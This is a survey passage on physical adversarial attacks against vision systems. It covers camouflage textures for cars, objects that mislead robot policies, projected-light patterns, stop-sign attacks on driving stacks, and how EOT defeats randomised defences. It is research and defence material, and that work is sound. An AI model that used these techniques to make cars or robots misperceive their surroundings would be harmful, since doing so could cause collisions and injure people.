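Low accuracy means the attack succeeded. The ordinary diverse input attack weakened slightly as the print turned and shrank, while the smoothed version became stronger. The table has no figures for clean prints in the same arrangements, so we can't tell how many errors the camera and the rotation caused by themselves. Smoothing did help on printed images, at least for turns of up to 15 degrees.

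### Perspective sampling in 2026

Rotation, shifting and uniform rescaling leave out the slant that appears when a camera moves to one side. In *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Liang, Cao and Xiao (2026) added this slant to the sampled transformations. At each of ten steps, their attack averages the gradients over 20 warped copies of the picture and updates the perturbation with momentum, within a budget of 16 levels.

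Each warp comes from moving the picture's four corners, whose positions determine the perspective. If all four move independently, the chance of a simpler transformation, in which opposite sides stay parallel, is only about 1 in 70,000. The attack therefore moves all four independently in only 40% of copies. In the rest, it moves fewer corners freely and places the others to form a parallelogram (30% of all copies), a rectangle (20%) or the picture's original shape in a new position (10%).

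Liang and colleagues built the perturbations on ResNet-50 and tested them on that network and seven others. The average success rate was 82.9%, slightly above the 82.2% of the best earlier method they tested. Perspective contributed to the result, since average success fell from 80.7% with all four corners moving freely to 77.0% without the two terms that produce the slant.

Success also depended on the range of warps. It rose from 76.2% with very small corner movements to 82.9% when corners could move by up to 30% of the picture's width and height, then fell to 78.1% at 45%. Liang and colleagues explain that small warps add little variety, while very large ones distort the picture so much that the gradients become less useful. Yuan and Zhang also found little reliable benefit from strengthening transformations beyond a certain point.

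Despite its name, the method hasn't been shown to produce perturbations that survive a change of viewpoint. Liang and colleagues wanted perturbations that transfer to other networks, and they describe viewpoint only as a geometric motivation. They tested the pictures as flat digital files, without warping them or putting them in front of a camera. Xiang and colleagues give a reason to expect some connection between transfer to other networks and robustness to viewpoint. A transformation followed by a classifier is a kind of classifier, so an unfamiliar pose is like an unfamiliar network. An attack that depends less on the details of one may therefore depend less on the details of the other. Testing the perspective-sampled pictures at a range of camera angles would show how far this holds.

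## Objects designed to fool models from many viewpoints

An attacker who changes the surface of an object, rather than a single picture of it, can make a pattern that fools a model from many directions. In simulation, one pattern fooled a classifier from all 64,800 directions researchers tried. These patterns usually work less well on real objects, at steep angles, and against models the attacker couldn't access. Cars and robots also combine many camera frames before they act, so a pattern can fool most frames without changing their behaviour.

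### Attaching the perturbation to a surface

An image perturbation specifies a change for each position in a picture. A texture instead specifies a colour for each point on an object, so it shifts, narrows and passes out of sight with the surface when the camera moves. The attacker can also colour sides of the object that a single picture wouldn't show.

As in EOT, the attacker carries the gradient from the pixels of each view back to the texture. This requires a differentiable renderer, a program that draws the object and calculates how each pixel depends on the surface. In ordinary graphics software, a pixel can change abruptly, such as when one surface starts to hide another, and there is no useful gradient at such a jump. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a renderer that replaces these jumps with gradual transitions.

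A texture also reduces the conflict between views, because opposite sides of an object have no visible points in common. Under an L-infinity limit, the attacker can change every point on the front of a mug by the maximum amount to fool a camera there, and do the same on the back for another camera. A rotated picture shows the same pixels at every angle, so one set of changes has to work for all of them. Neighbouring views of a solid object still share most of their points, so their gradients can still cancel.

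Another problem is that surfaces hidden in a given view get no gradient from the model, but the usual penalty on abrupt colour changes still applies to them. The penalty gradually smooths away the pattern the attack built from earlier views. Liu's team block changes to any point the current view doesn't show. Removing this block lowered their success rates by about 9 to 10 percentage points, and removing the penalty lowered them by 13 to 14.

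### Fast gradient steps around a whole object

Yao, So and colleagues applied repeated FGSM steps to textures in *On Multiview Robustness of 3D Adversarial Attacks* (2020). They built computer models of five real objects from photographs: two running shoes, a pineapple, a power drill and a teddy bear. They rendered each object from a fixed distance at every whole degree of altitude and azimuth, which gives 180 × 360 = 64,800 views per object.

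If r(T, v) is the picture of an object with texture T from direction v, the loss is a sum over the training views that the classifier still gets right:

L(T) = −Σᵥ log p(y | r(T, v))

Each step then changes the texture by

T ← T + ε · sign(∇L(T))

with ε = 0.001. This is the FGSM formula applied to points on a surface, with a loss that covers many pictures. The steps continue until the classifier gets every training view wrong.

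A texture for a grey running shoe, trained on every third degree in each direction (7,200 views), fooled Inception v3 on all 64,800 views. Training on every tenth degree (648 views) produced a texture that fooled it on 99.9% of them. With 648 training views, textures for three of the other objects also fooled it more than 99% of the time, but the teddy bear's texture did so only 81.9% of the time.

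Every test view was within about 2 degrees of a training view on the finer grid and less than 10 degrees on the coarser one. The results show that a texture can work between closely spaced views, but not that it works on a side of the object that the attacker left out. Yao's team also kept the camera distance fixed. For one object, they found that the model labeled some views correctly again once the camera moved beyond a certain range.

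Even without a perturbation, Inception v3 misclassified 34.9% of the shoe's views. One reason may be that spacing the views by whole degrees crowds them near the top and bottom. About half of the views lie more than 45 degrees above or below the horizontal, although those directions make up only 29% of the sphere. Errors on the unperturbed shoe can't explain a success rate of 100%, but they affect the results on other networks. The texture made for Inception v3 fooled eleven other classifiers on at least 93% of views. A texture made for MNASNet, a small network for phones, had much less effect on AlexNet, which misclassified 46.1% of views with the texture and 35.7% without it.

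The size of the perturbation is uncertain. Yao and colleagues set no limit on the total change, though they judged the result unnoticeable. The attack on Inception v3 took 19 iterations, so the formula implies a change of at most 0.019, or about 5 levels out of 255 if texture values run from 0 to 1. But their printed procedure takes a separate step for each view, so the total could be far larger. They also found that repeated steps worked better than a single FGSM step.

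### Robots with a camera on the wrist

A camera on a robot's wrist changes viewpoint whenever the arm moves. Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Patch*, attacked a visuomotor policy, a network that turns camera images directly into movements. In simulation, the policy had to guide a gripper to a soup can. The researchers placed a mustard bottle nearby and optimised its texture with EOT to draw the gripper towards the bottle.

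For comparison, they optimised the top face of a thin slab in the same way, as a flat patch. They ran 500 trials per setting, all from starting positions where the policy could normally succeed. The table gives results for some of the viewing angles tested.

| Viewing angle | Went to flat patch | Went to solid object | Missed can, flat patch | Missed can, solid object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10° | 73.0% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 79.0% |
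| 20–30° | 54.8% | 62.0% | 66.8% | 77.0% |
| 40–50° | 31.0% | 60.0% | 56.6% | 70.0% |
| 60–70° | 15.0% | 40.0% | 48.8% | 55.0% |
| 70–90° | 10.6% | 34.2% | 44.2% | 56.6% |

A flat patch viewed at 80 degrees shows only about a sixth of its area. A bottle still has a textured side facing the camera as it turns, so its attack weakened more slowly, but its targeted success still fell by more than half between the smallest and largest angles. Lee's team held out no range of angles for testing, so these results describe the kinds of views used to create the attack.

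With still pictures, causing any error is usually easier than causing a chosen one, but the robot experiments gave the opposite result. A texture that drew the gripper towards the bottle made the robot miss the can in 81.8% of trials, compared with 15.2% for a texture that only disrupted its movements. Lee and colleagues explain that a disrupted robot soon turns the camera away from the bottle and recovers, whereas a robot heading for the bottle keeps it in view.

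The attack also had to work at distances from 25 to 80 cm. Lee's team optimised a coarse pattern for distant views first, then added fine detail for closer ones. This drew the gripper to the bottle in 80.4% of trials on average, compared with 73.7% when they mixed all distances from the start and 67.0% when they began with close views. Success was lowest, at 61.6%, when the gripper started nearest to the bottle, possibly because a shorter approach gives the texture less time to divert the robot.

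### Camouflage for cars

A car's camouflage has to fool detectors from every side and over a wide range of distances. Liu and colleagues optimised one texture against four detectors at once, including the convolutional network YOLOv3 and the transformer Swin-T. In the driving simulator CARLA, they viewed the car from 36 directions, at camera elevations of 0 to 50 degrees and distances of 5 to 40 metres. They trained at 60 locations and tested at 20 others, so the test backgrounds were new, but they describe no separate set of test angles.

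An attack counted as successful if the detector's confidence in the car fell below 50%. The success rate was 76.8% on the four detectors the attack had used, 82.1% on other convolutional detectors and 80.0% on other transformers. The detectors it had not used were fooled more often, presumably because they were easier to fool to begin with.

Gradients from different detectors can cancel, just as gradients from different poses can. Liu's team divide the texture into small squares and, within each one, adjust the gradients to remove conflicts and make their lengths similar before combining them. Applying this adjustment to the whole texture gave a success rate of 62.9% on the four detectors, 14 points lower than with small squares. A single adjustment for the whole car can't account for gradients that may conflict on a door but not on the roof.

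Most earlier camouflage worked worst when the camera was level with the car and directly to its side. Liu's texture also weakened there, but less. The researchers attribute the weakness to the larger uncamouflaged area in side views and to attacks that concentrate their effect on the front and rear. During optimisation, they blanked out random parts of the texture so that the attack couldn't depend on a few small areas. Omitting this step lowered success by 6 to 7 points.

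Many driving systems combine images from several cameras into a single map of the surroundings seen from above. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, attack this map directly. They render each scene with and without a car and compare the network's internal maps. They then change the car's texture to shrink the difference near its position, so that the map looks as if the car weren't there. In their simulations, small adversarial patches had roughly the same effect as normal paint, partly because a patch covers so little of the car.

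Lyu's team then applied the texture to a full-size Audi and collected 150 samples from different directions and distances. With the camouflage, models that the attack had not used failed to detect an average of 51.2% of the cars they detected with normal paint.

### Patterns made of light

Han, Deng and Huang (2026), in *VIPA*, projected a faint pattern onto objects such as an envelope and a jersey. They photographed each scene from 18 positions to simulate how it reflects projected light, then optimised a single pattern to work from all 18. They tested the pattern on real photographs from 20 new positions per scene, using Inception v3 and two newer classifiers. For the envelope, the new positions were 63 to 75 cm away and 10 to 57 degrees to the side.

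Over five scenes, the classifiers gave a wrong label 74.9% of the time and the attacker's chosen label 32.0% of the time. An earlier method, which optimised a pattern for one view and for each classifier separately, reached 58.3% and 7.2%. It also used a different simulation, so the number of views may not explain the whole difference.

Han and colleagues isolated the effect of the number of views in three further scenes, where they changed nothing else.

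| Views used in optimisation | Any wrong label | Chosen label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.7% | 10.2% |
| 5 | 68.5% | 20.7% |
| 9 | 79.3% | 29.4% |
| 12 | 82.8% | 38.9% |
| 18 | 90.9% | 51.5% |

The targeted results are more convincing evidence because a change of angle alone would rarely make the model choose the attacker's label. Going from one view to 18 increased the visible colour difference by only about 11%. By the √K rule, 18 views with unrelated gradients would need a perturbation about four times as large, so the gradients for these views were probably substantially aligned.

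Unlike a texture, projected light isn't attached to the object. Han and colleagues report that even a slight movement of the object can misalign the pattern and force them to start again. Dark surfaces and plants with dense leaves also caused failures. Neither their attack nor the earlier ones could make the classifiers mistake a teddy bear for sunscreen, which shares few visual features with the toy.

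### From simulation to the world

Two of the texture studies tested the same attack in simulation and on real objects. Lee and colleagues reported how often the robot went to the adversarial object.

| Test | Simulated | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Lee, cube, first setting | 71.6% | 60.0% |
| Lee, cylinder, first setting | 76.2% | 73.3% |
| Lee, cube, second setting | 72.8% | 50.0% |
| Lee, cylinder, second setting | 75.4% | 53.3% |
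| Liu, the four detectors used | 76.8% | 65.7% |
| Liu, other convolutional detectors | 82.1% | 72.8% |
| Liu, other transformers | 80.0% | 70.6% |

Each of Lee's figures from physical tests comes from 30 trials, so chance could move it by up to about 18 points. The 3-point loss for the first cylinder could easily be chance, but the two losses of more than 20 points in the second setting are harder to explain that way. Liu and colleagues used a 1:18 model car for their physical test, so their results don't show how much effectiveness the texture would lose on a full-size vehicle outdoors.

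Lee's team attribute the losses to lighting, shadows and print quality. Success rates were 47% to 57% under steady dim or bright light, but fell to 37% and 33% in the two settings when the light changed during the task. According to *R-PGA* (2026), most camouflage methods idealise lighting or ignore it, and neglect how the painted material reflects light. It also criticises optimising for average performance, which can leave camouflage so sensitive to its surroundings that a small error in the simulated colour or light may defeat it.

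The model attacked in simulation can also differ from the one used on the road. Lyu's team found that models trained on real street photographs performed much worse on CARLA's images, so the team had to retrain them briefly on 500 simulated samples before it could measure an attack. Its digital results therefore come from slightly different networks than a car would use.

An attack loses about as much effectiveness against an unfamiliar model as it does outside the simulator. Lee's texture, built against a ResNet-18 policy, drew that policy to the bottle in 79.1% of simulated trials, but drew policies based on three other networks to it in only 57% to 71%. An attacker outside the laboratory would probably face both losses. The 51.2% that Lyu and colleagues measured on the Audi already includes both, so it is a more realistic guide than most of the simulated rates.

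### From missed frames to missed stops

A car's detector processes one frame at a time, but a tracker links the detections, and the planner acts on the tracker's output. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a complete driving system run the sign. They printed full-size signs and filmed them from a realistic roadside angle at distances from 45 to 4 metres. They then gave a simulated car the detection rates measured at each distance.

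The attacks hid the sign in 5% to 71% of cases on average, depending on the attack and the detector. But the simulated car stopped correctly in every run at 25, 30 and 35 miles per hour. From 30 miles per hour it needed about 15 metres to stop, and one detector still found the altered sign in 90.4% of frames at 15 to 20 metres. The attacks mostly succeeded further away, when the car still had plenty of time to detect the sign as it got closer.

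The highest component success rate, 71.2%, was also misleading. It is an average over nine distance ranges, and in the five furthest the detector couldn't find an unaltered sign either. By the same calculation, an unaltered sign would have had an "attack success rate" of about 66%.

Wang's team then redesigned the attacks to reflect how a car approaches a sign. The sign's width in the image, s, is inversely proportional to its distance, so at a constant speed the number of frames with a width near s is proportional to 1/s². A width near 50 pixels therefore occurs in four times as many frames as one near 100. Earlier attacks had sampled all widths equally during EOT, which gave too much weight to close views. The new versions matched the true distribution and concentrated on distances at which a missed detection could still affect braking. Across the cases tested, the car now ran the sign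 in 10% to 100% of runs, averaging about 70%.

The original finding of no violations also depended on the car's settings. At 35 miles per hour with gentle braking, one of the existing attacks made the car run the stop sign in 20% of runs with one alternative tracker and 50% with another, but never with hard braking. An existing adversarial T-shirt led to collisions with pedestrians in about 47% of simulated runs before any redesign. Fooling the model on single frames can clearly affect what the car does, but how much depends on when the failures occur during the approach.

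Published attacks can also fail against commercial cars. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four recent car models from popular brands. They built two versions of each of three published attacks, using a different detector for each version, and tested all six on five pairings of a car and a sign type. In 28 of the 30 combinations, the car recognised the altered sign in all three runs. In the other two, both involving the same car's stop-sign function, the attack worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested the attacks on models they weren't built on.

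Three of the four cars remembered a sign after detecting it. The researchers showed a sign to a parked car for as little as one second, hid it for a minute, then drove past the spot. The car still responded as if the sign were there. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If there are N such moments and the attack independently succeeds at each with probability q, then

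P(sign stays hidden) = qᴺ

P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

With q = 0.5 and N = 5, an attempt to hide a sign succeeds only 3% of the time, but an attempt to create a false sign succeeds 97% of the time. Surviving changes of viewpoint is therefore crucial for hiding a sign, while a false sign may need to work from only one position on the approach.

But memory can't explain most of the attacks' failures in the test. The one car without memory resisted all six attacks it faced, and the only car that an attack fooled had it. The attacks more likely failed because the attackers lacked access to the cars' own models, though these tests can't separate that from the effects of distance and angle. The researchers also drove at only 5 miles per hour, in bright sunshine, so the results may not apply at normal speeds or in poor light.

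*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the 2023 stop-sign results as a reason to test attacks on real hardware with the whole driving system running. It also cites a counterexample, in which patches on the road made an automated steering system leave its lane before a driver could react. Measures of complete drives, such as the driving score in *AD²* (2026), help to compare such cases. That score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a penalty for violations, so a car that finishes its route but runs one stop sign scores 80 out of 100.

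Some newer systems plan a path directly from camera images, without a separate detector and tracker. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches against such planners using recorded drives. One planner's score fell by at most 3.3% across many drives, although digital perturbations badly damaged its performance. On a single drive, the most resistant planner lost 10.2%. The patches never sent the car off the road or the wrong way. They mainly caused frontal collisions, so a small drop in the average score can still include serious failures.

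Researchers have also begun to use textures to attack vision-language models. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) covers the whole vehicle and disturbs the model's internal representation of the image, so the attack doesn't depend on one question. *Tex3D* (2026) puts textures on objects that robots handle under spoken or written instructions. Both papers give as a reason for covering the full surface that the effect of a flat patch depends on viewpoint, which agrees with Lee's measurements on simpler robot policies.

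A change of viewpoint can help the attacker. In *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion*, Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2026) designed a fixed camouflage that makes a detector's error in locating a vehicle grow from frame to frame as the viewing angle changes. The tracker registers this growing error as movement, so a parked vehicle can appear to pull out into the road, and the self-driving car's planner brakes. Ju's team rendered the camouflage into three-frame sequences of recorded street scenes and caused hard braking in up to 87.5% of cases. This figure is a best case, because they chose sequences with a large change of angle and, for some vehicle types, optimised and tested on the same scene. Tracking over time normally filters out a single bad frame, but here it passes the error on to the planner because the vehicle stays visible and its false movement is consistent.

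## Rotating the input as a defence

Moving a perturbation weakens it, so a defender could rotate, crop or resize every picture before classifying it, or flag any picture whose label changes when it is rotated. Both schemes worked well in early tests against attackers who didn't know about them. But an attacker who knows how the defender transforms pictures can optimise a perturbation over the full range of those transformations, and this kind of attack completely defeated a leading random defence. Rotation also causes errors on ordinary pictures.

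### Random resizing and padding

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization*, added two random steps in front of a classifier that normally takes pictures of 299 by 299 pixels. The first step resizes the picture to r by r pixels, where r is a random whole number from 299 to 330. The second places it at a random position in a frame of 331 by 331 pixels and fills the rest with zeros. A picture of size r fits into the frame in (332 − r)² positions, so the number of possible results is

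Σ (332 − r)² = 12,528, for r from 299 to 330

The defence requires no extra training and hardly any extra computing time. Xie's team tested it on 5,000 ImageNet pictures that all four of their networks classified correctly. With the random steps in place, Inception v3 still classified 97.3% of the clean pictures correctly. The table shows its accuracy under attack. In the last column, which covers only 500 pictures, the attacker knew about the defence and computed each perturbation for 21 fixed combinations of size and position.

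| Attack | No defence | Random steps, attacker unaware | Random steps, attacker plans for 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 2 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 41.2% |
| FGSM, budget 5 | 31.1% | 54.5% | 34.0% |
| FGSM, budget 10 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 81.3% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 62.9% |

Against an unaware attacker, the random steps undid nearly every iterative attack but only some of the FGSM ones. For FGSM at a budget of 10, the net gain in accuracy was 19 percentage points, equal to less than a third of the pictures on which the attack had fooled the network. Iterative attacks were also more fragile than FGSM in the print tests and in some of the rotation tests. However, the choice of attacks made the defence look stronger, because DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack may leave a picture only just across the boundary between two labels.

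Changing the colours helped much less than moving the pixels. When Xie and colleagues randomly varied only the brightness, accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 10 was 33.2%, almost the same as with no defence. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack, accuracy was 34.5%, compared with 96.9% for resizing and padding. Even a tiny change of scale undid most of the iterative attacks. Enlarging pictures from 330 to 331 pixels a side raised accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack from 2.6% to 97.8%, and under FGSM at a budget of 2 from 30.8% to 56.2%.

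The team entered the defence, combined with an adversarially trained network, in a contest at the 2017 NIPS conference. The entry came second, according to the contest report, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018). It averaged its predictions over 30 random patterns for each picture and scored 0.924. The same network without the random steps scored 0.773, which would have put it 56th out of 107.

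### Flagging pictures whose label changes

A detector doesn't try to recover the correct label. It looks for pictures on which the classifier's output changes too much after a small transformation. *Beating Attackers At Their Own Games* (2020) describes the usual procedure:

1. Run the network on the picture x and record the output of one layer, f(x).
2. Apply several transformations T₁, T₂ and so on, such as a rotation, a change of scale or a blur, and record the same layer's output each time.
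3. For each transformation, add up the absolute differences between the two outputs, which gives rₗ = ‖f(Tₗ(x)) − f(x)‖₁.
4. Combine these distances into one score and flag the picture if the score exceeds a threshold.

Lowering the threshold catches more adversarial pictures but also flags more clean ones.

*Natural and Adversarial Error Detection* (2019) uses a mirror image as the transformation. If p and q are the classifier's probabilities for the picture and its mirror image, the score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

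D = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

If a classifier with two categories gives probabilities of 90% and 10% for both a picture and its mirror image, the score is 0. If it swaps the two probabilities for the mirror image, the score is about 1.76. On 5,000 ImageNet pictures, this score separated adversarial pictures well from unaltered ones, including unaltered ones that the classifier got wrong. Mirroring suits this purpose because it moves almost every pixel without interpolation, and most objects are just as easy to recognise when mirrored.

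*Metamorphic Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning Models With Affine Transformations* (2019) rotates each picture by half a degree to detect adversarial examples. On 2,000 new pictures, the detector correctly identified 79.3% of the adversarial ones and 97% of the clean ones. At some other angles, the change in confidence for adversarial pictures overlapped with the normal range for clean ones, which made detection less accurate.

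A 3% rate of false alarms is high if attacks are rare. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 pictures are adversarial. The detector would catch about 79 of them but also flag about 3,000 clean pictures, so fewer than 3% of its alarms would be genuine.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Through Image Transformation* (Tian, Yang and Cai, 2018) reported a higher detection rate using rotations and shifts, catching nearly 99% of adversarial examples from an attacker who didn't know about the method. Against white-box attacks, Tian, Yang and Cai chose the transformations at random and caught around 70%. *Towards Understanding and Harnessing the Effect of Image Transformation in Adversarial Detection* (2022) found that no single transformation detects adversarial examples reliably and that a combination of nine works better.

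An adversarial example can still be misclassified after rotation and trigger a detector. FGSM's high success rate on rotated pictures counts any wrong label, even if rotation changes one wrong label to another, and a detector can flag that change. A targeted example optimised over many poses is harder to detect because the classifier gives it the same wrong label in most of them, and the detector treats a stable label as a sign of a clean picture.

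### When the attacker plans for the defence

Luo and colleagues considered an attacker who computes the perturbation for the cropped picture, knowing that the defender crops pictures. The defender can then move the crop, which restored most of the lost accuracy in the tests described earlier. Luo's team saw this as an advantage over adversarial training, since a defender can choose a new crop for each picture as it arrives but can't retrain the network then.

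The defender doesn't need to know where the object is, either. Luo's team chose three regions of each picture using a saliency model, which predicts the parts that attract people's attention, and averaged the classifier's scores over them. This raised top-5 accuracy from about 1% or less to between 70.8% and 81.6% on pictures altered by the slow search of Szegedy and colleagues. However, those perturbations were designed to mislead only the classifier, and an attacker who knew about the defence could try to mislead the saliency model as well.

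The ten-number classifier is the strongest case for Luo's argument. At every budget, the attack failed in at least one of the ten positions, so a defender who could use any of them would always have a safe one. That result depended on the clean score staying the same after every shift. A real defender can use only transformations that leave the object recognisable, and the attacker can learn which ones those are.

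An attacker who knows the range of the defender's choices can therefore apply EOT over that range, without having to guess the next choice. The perturbation may not need to be much larger, because similar crops and sizes tend to have similar gradients.

In Xie's own tests, when the attacker planned for 21 patterns, FGSM at a budget of 10 reduced accuracy to 32.8%, about the same as with no defence. The Carlini–Wagner attack, planned for the same 21 patterns, left accuracy at 62.9%. Xie's team argued that planning for all 12,528 patterns was "computationally impossible" and might never produce a working perturbation.

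*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) showed that an attacker doesn't need to try every pattern. Athalye and colleagues concluded that the attack on 21 patterns had overfitted to that fixed set, so they used EOT, which draws new random patterns at each step. Inception v3's accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%, even though their budget of about 8 levels was smaller than Xie's 10. On 1,000 pictures with random target labels, they reported a success rate of 100%, counting an attack as successful only if it worked in all ten random trials. The same method defeated another defence, which cropped and rescaled pictures.

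The contest entry also used adversarial training, but this probably wouldn't have protected it against EOT. Without the random steps, the network was only 0.9% accurate under the Carlini–Wagner attack, so almost all of its resistance to that attack came from the randomisation, which EOT can overcome.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner call the general problem obfuscated gradients. A defence that obfuscates gradients makes them hard to use, so the attacker's search fails even though effective perturbations still exist. When the defence transforms the input at random, a gradient computed for one transformation is of little use against the next. The three researchers examined nine defences from a 2018 machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partly.

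They also listed warning signs, including a single-step attack outperforming an iterative one. An iterative attack with useful gradients should always be at least as strong. Xie's results show this sign clearly, since FGSM did more damage to the defended Inception v3 than the Carlini–Wagner attack, even when the attacker planned for 21 patterns.

The absence of such signs doesn't prove that a defence works. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) studied defences that inject random noise into a network. They found that researchers had begun to treat checking for five common signs of obfuscated gradients as a sufficient test, although some defences with obfuscated gradients don't show them. The only convincing test is a serious attempt to break the particular defence.

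Random transformations can still stop an attacker who doesn't know about them. They also make an informed attacker compute more gradients. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner don't count this as added robustness, because a defence is no stronger if breaking it takes ten seconds instead of one. The benefit against ordinary attacks can also be small. In Su and Balogh's 2025 tests of CLIP, combining nine altered views restored little of the lost accuracy.

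### Errors caused by pose alone

Rotating every picture as a defence also causes mistakes. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues measured these mistakes without adding any perturbation. They tested each picture at all 775 combinations of 31 angles (up to 30 degrees) and 25 shifts (up to about 10% of the picture's size), and counted it as correct only if the network classified every combination correctly. The table shows the accuracy of ordinarily trained networks.

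| Position of the picture | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.3% | 92.6% | 76.0% |
| One random rotation and shift | 94.2% | 60.9% | 63.4% |
| Worst of 10 random choices | 73.3% | 20.1% | 47.8% |
| Worst of 775 combinations | 26.0% | 2.8% | 31.4% |

An attacker can often exploit this weakness with ten random attempts, without using the gradient. Following the gradient worked less well, leaving ImageNet accuracy at 63.1%. The loss rises and falls repeatedly as a picture turns or shifts, so a gradient search can easily get stuck at a small peak. The missing corners of a rotated picture aren't the main cause of the errors. When Engstrom and colleagues added a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was 15.4%, even lower than without the border.

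These errors limit rotation's value as a defence. On ImageNet, a random rotation of up to 30 degrees, without a shift, reduced accuracy on clean pictures by 8 percentage points. In tests by Xiang and colleagues, a 15-degree rotation reduced FGSM's success rate by only slightly more. The two studies used different networks, but a defender could evidently lose about as much on clean pictures as it gains on attacked ones. Thang and Matsui proposed rotation as a defence, but they chose the best angle for each picture, which a defender couldn't do.

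Classifying several slightly rotated and shifted copies of a picture and taking the most common label reduces the risk that one bad angle decides the result. Engstrom's team tested this with random rotations of up to 15 degrees and shifts of up to 5%. For an ordinary ImageNet network, it raised worst-case accuracy from 31.4% to 40.2% and lowered accuracy on unmoved pictures from 76.0% to 73.2%. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on unmoved pictures fell much further, from 92.6% to 80.4%, while worst-case accuracy rose only from 2.8% to 7.9%.

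Solid objects can cause many more errors because they can appear upside down, from behind or very close up. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, tested Inception v3 on computer models of 30 objects, mostly vehicles. From ordinary viewpoints, it labelled 83.2% of the pictures correctly. When they chose the orientation, position and distance at random, the median accuracy per object was 3.09%. Distance explains part of this result, because correct answers were concentrated in poses close to the camera, where the object looks large.

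Alcorn and colleagues also started from poses that the network had labelled correctly and changed one angle at a time. The median smallest change that caused an error was 10.3 degrees for a turn about the vertical axis, 8.0 degrees for a forward or backward tilt, and 9.2 degrees for a sideways roll. Many poses failed after smaller changes. They tried only 100 random values per angle, so they may have missed smaller changes that would have caused an error. The starting poses were random, and a normal upright view may be more stable.

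Most of these errors also occurred in other networks. Of the poses that Inception v3 mislabelled with at least 90% confidence, AlexNet got a median of 99.9% wrong and ResNet-50 99.4%. The detector YOLOv3 got 75.5% wrong. An object in such a pose would probably fool these networks with or without a perturbation on its surface.

In *ViewFool*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022) searched for viewpoints that make a classifier misidentify unaltered objects. They used about a hundred pictures of each object to train a neural radiance field, a network that can draw the object from new positions. They then looked for a region of viewpoints that raised the classifier's loss, rather than a single viewpoint, because nobody can place a real camera at an exact position. They limited the search to views in which people could still recognise the object.

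In real photographs taken near the chosen viewpoints, ResNet-50 mislabelled seven of eight objects at least 81% of the time. It always labelled the eighth, an orange, correctly, presumably because an orange looks much the same from every side. Dong and colleagues also made a test set of 10,000 pictures of 100 computer-modelled objects from bad viewpoints. Most of the 40 classifiers they tried were right about 70% to 80% of the time from natural viewpoints, but the best on the new set, a large vision transformer, was right only 49.85% of the time.

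These results are for networks available between 2017 and 2022, so they don't show how often the best current models make such mistakes. Larger models and transformers did better in the ViewFool tests, and that improvement may have continued. But newer architectures haven't removed the problem, since results from 2026 showed that a 90-degree rotation affected DINOv2.

### Training for both kinds of robustness

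The obvious remedy for errors caused by pose is to train on rotated pictures. Engstrom's team found that random rotations and shifts during training raised worst-case accuracy from 2.8% to 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only from 31.4% to 32.9% on ImageNet. Trying ten random versions of each training picture and training on the one with the highest loss raised it to 69.2% on CIFAR-10 and 52.8% on ImageNet. Accuracy on unmoved ImageNet pictures stayed at 76%, but training took about six times as long. Adding voting raised the best worst-case accuracy to 82% on CIFAR-10 and 56% on ImageNet.

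Training on unusual poses of solid objects may not carry over to new objects. Alcorn's team added pictures of their 30 objects in difficult poses to AlexNet's training set. The error rate on random poses of those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%, but on seven other objects it fell only from 99.8% to 89.2%. Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023) extended the approach in *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*. They search for several separate groups of viewpoints that cause errors for each object and train the classifier on them. They report significant improvements for various classifiers and also offer a method for certifying robustness over a range of viewpoints around a given one.

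A defender can also use transformations to strengthen training against pixel perturbations. In *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2019) passed several fixed crops of each picture through the same network and averaged the results. For each training picture, they used PGD to find one perturbation that raised the total loss over all the crops, as in EOT, and trained the network to resist it. Because the crops are fixed, an attacker can compute the exact gradient.

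They report gains over ordinary adversarial training of 2.5 percentage points on MNIST, 3.7 on CIFAR-10 and 1.1 on a reduced version of ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is uncertain. Their detailed results give an accuracy under PGD of 54.4% with the new method, but list ordinary adversarial training at both 49.7% and 47.3%, so the gain could be 4.7 or 7.1 points. Under single-step FGSM, accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 56.4% to 59.4%.

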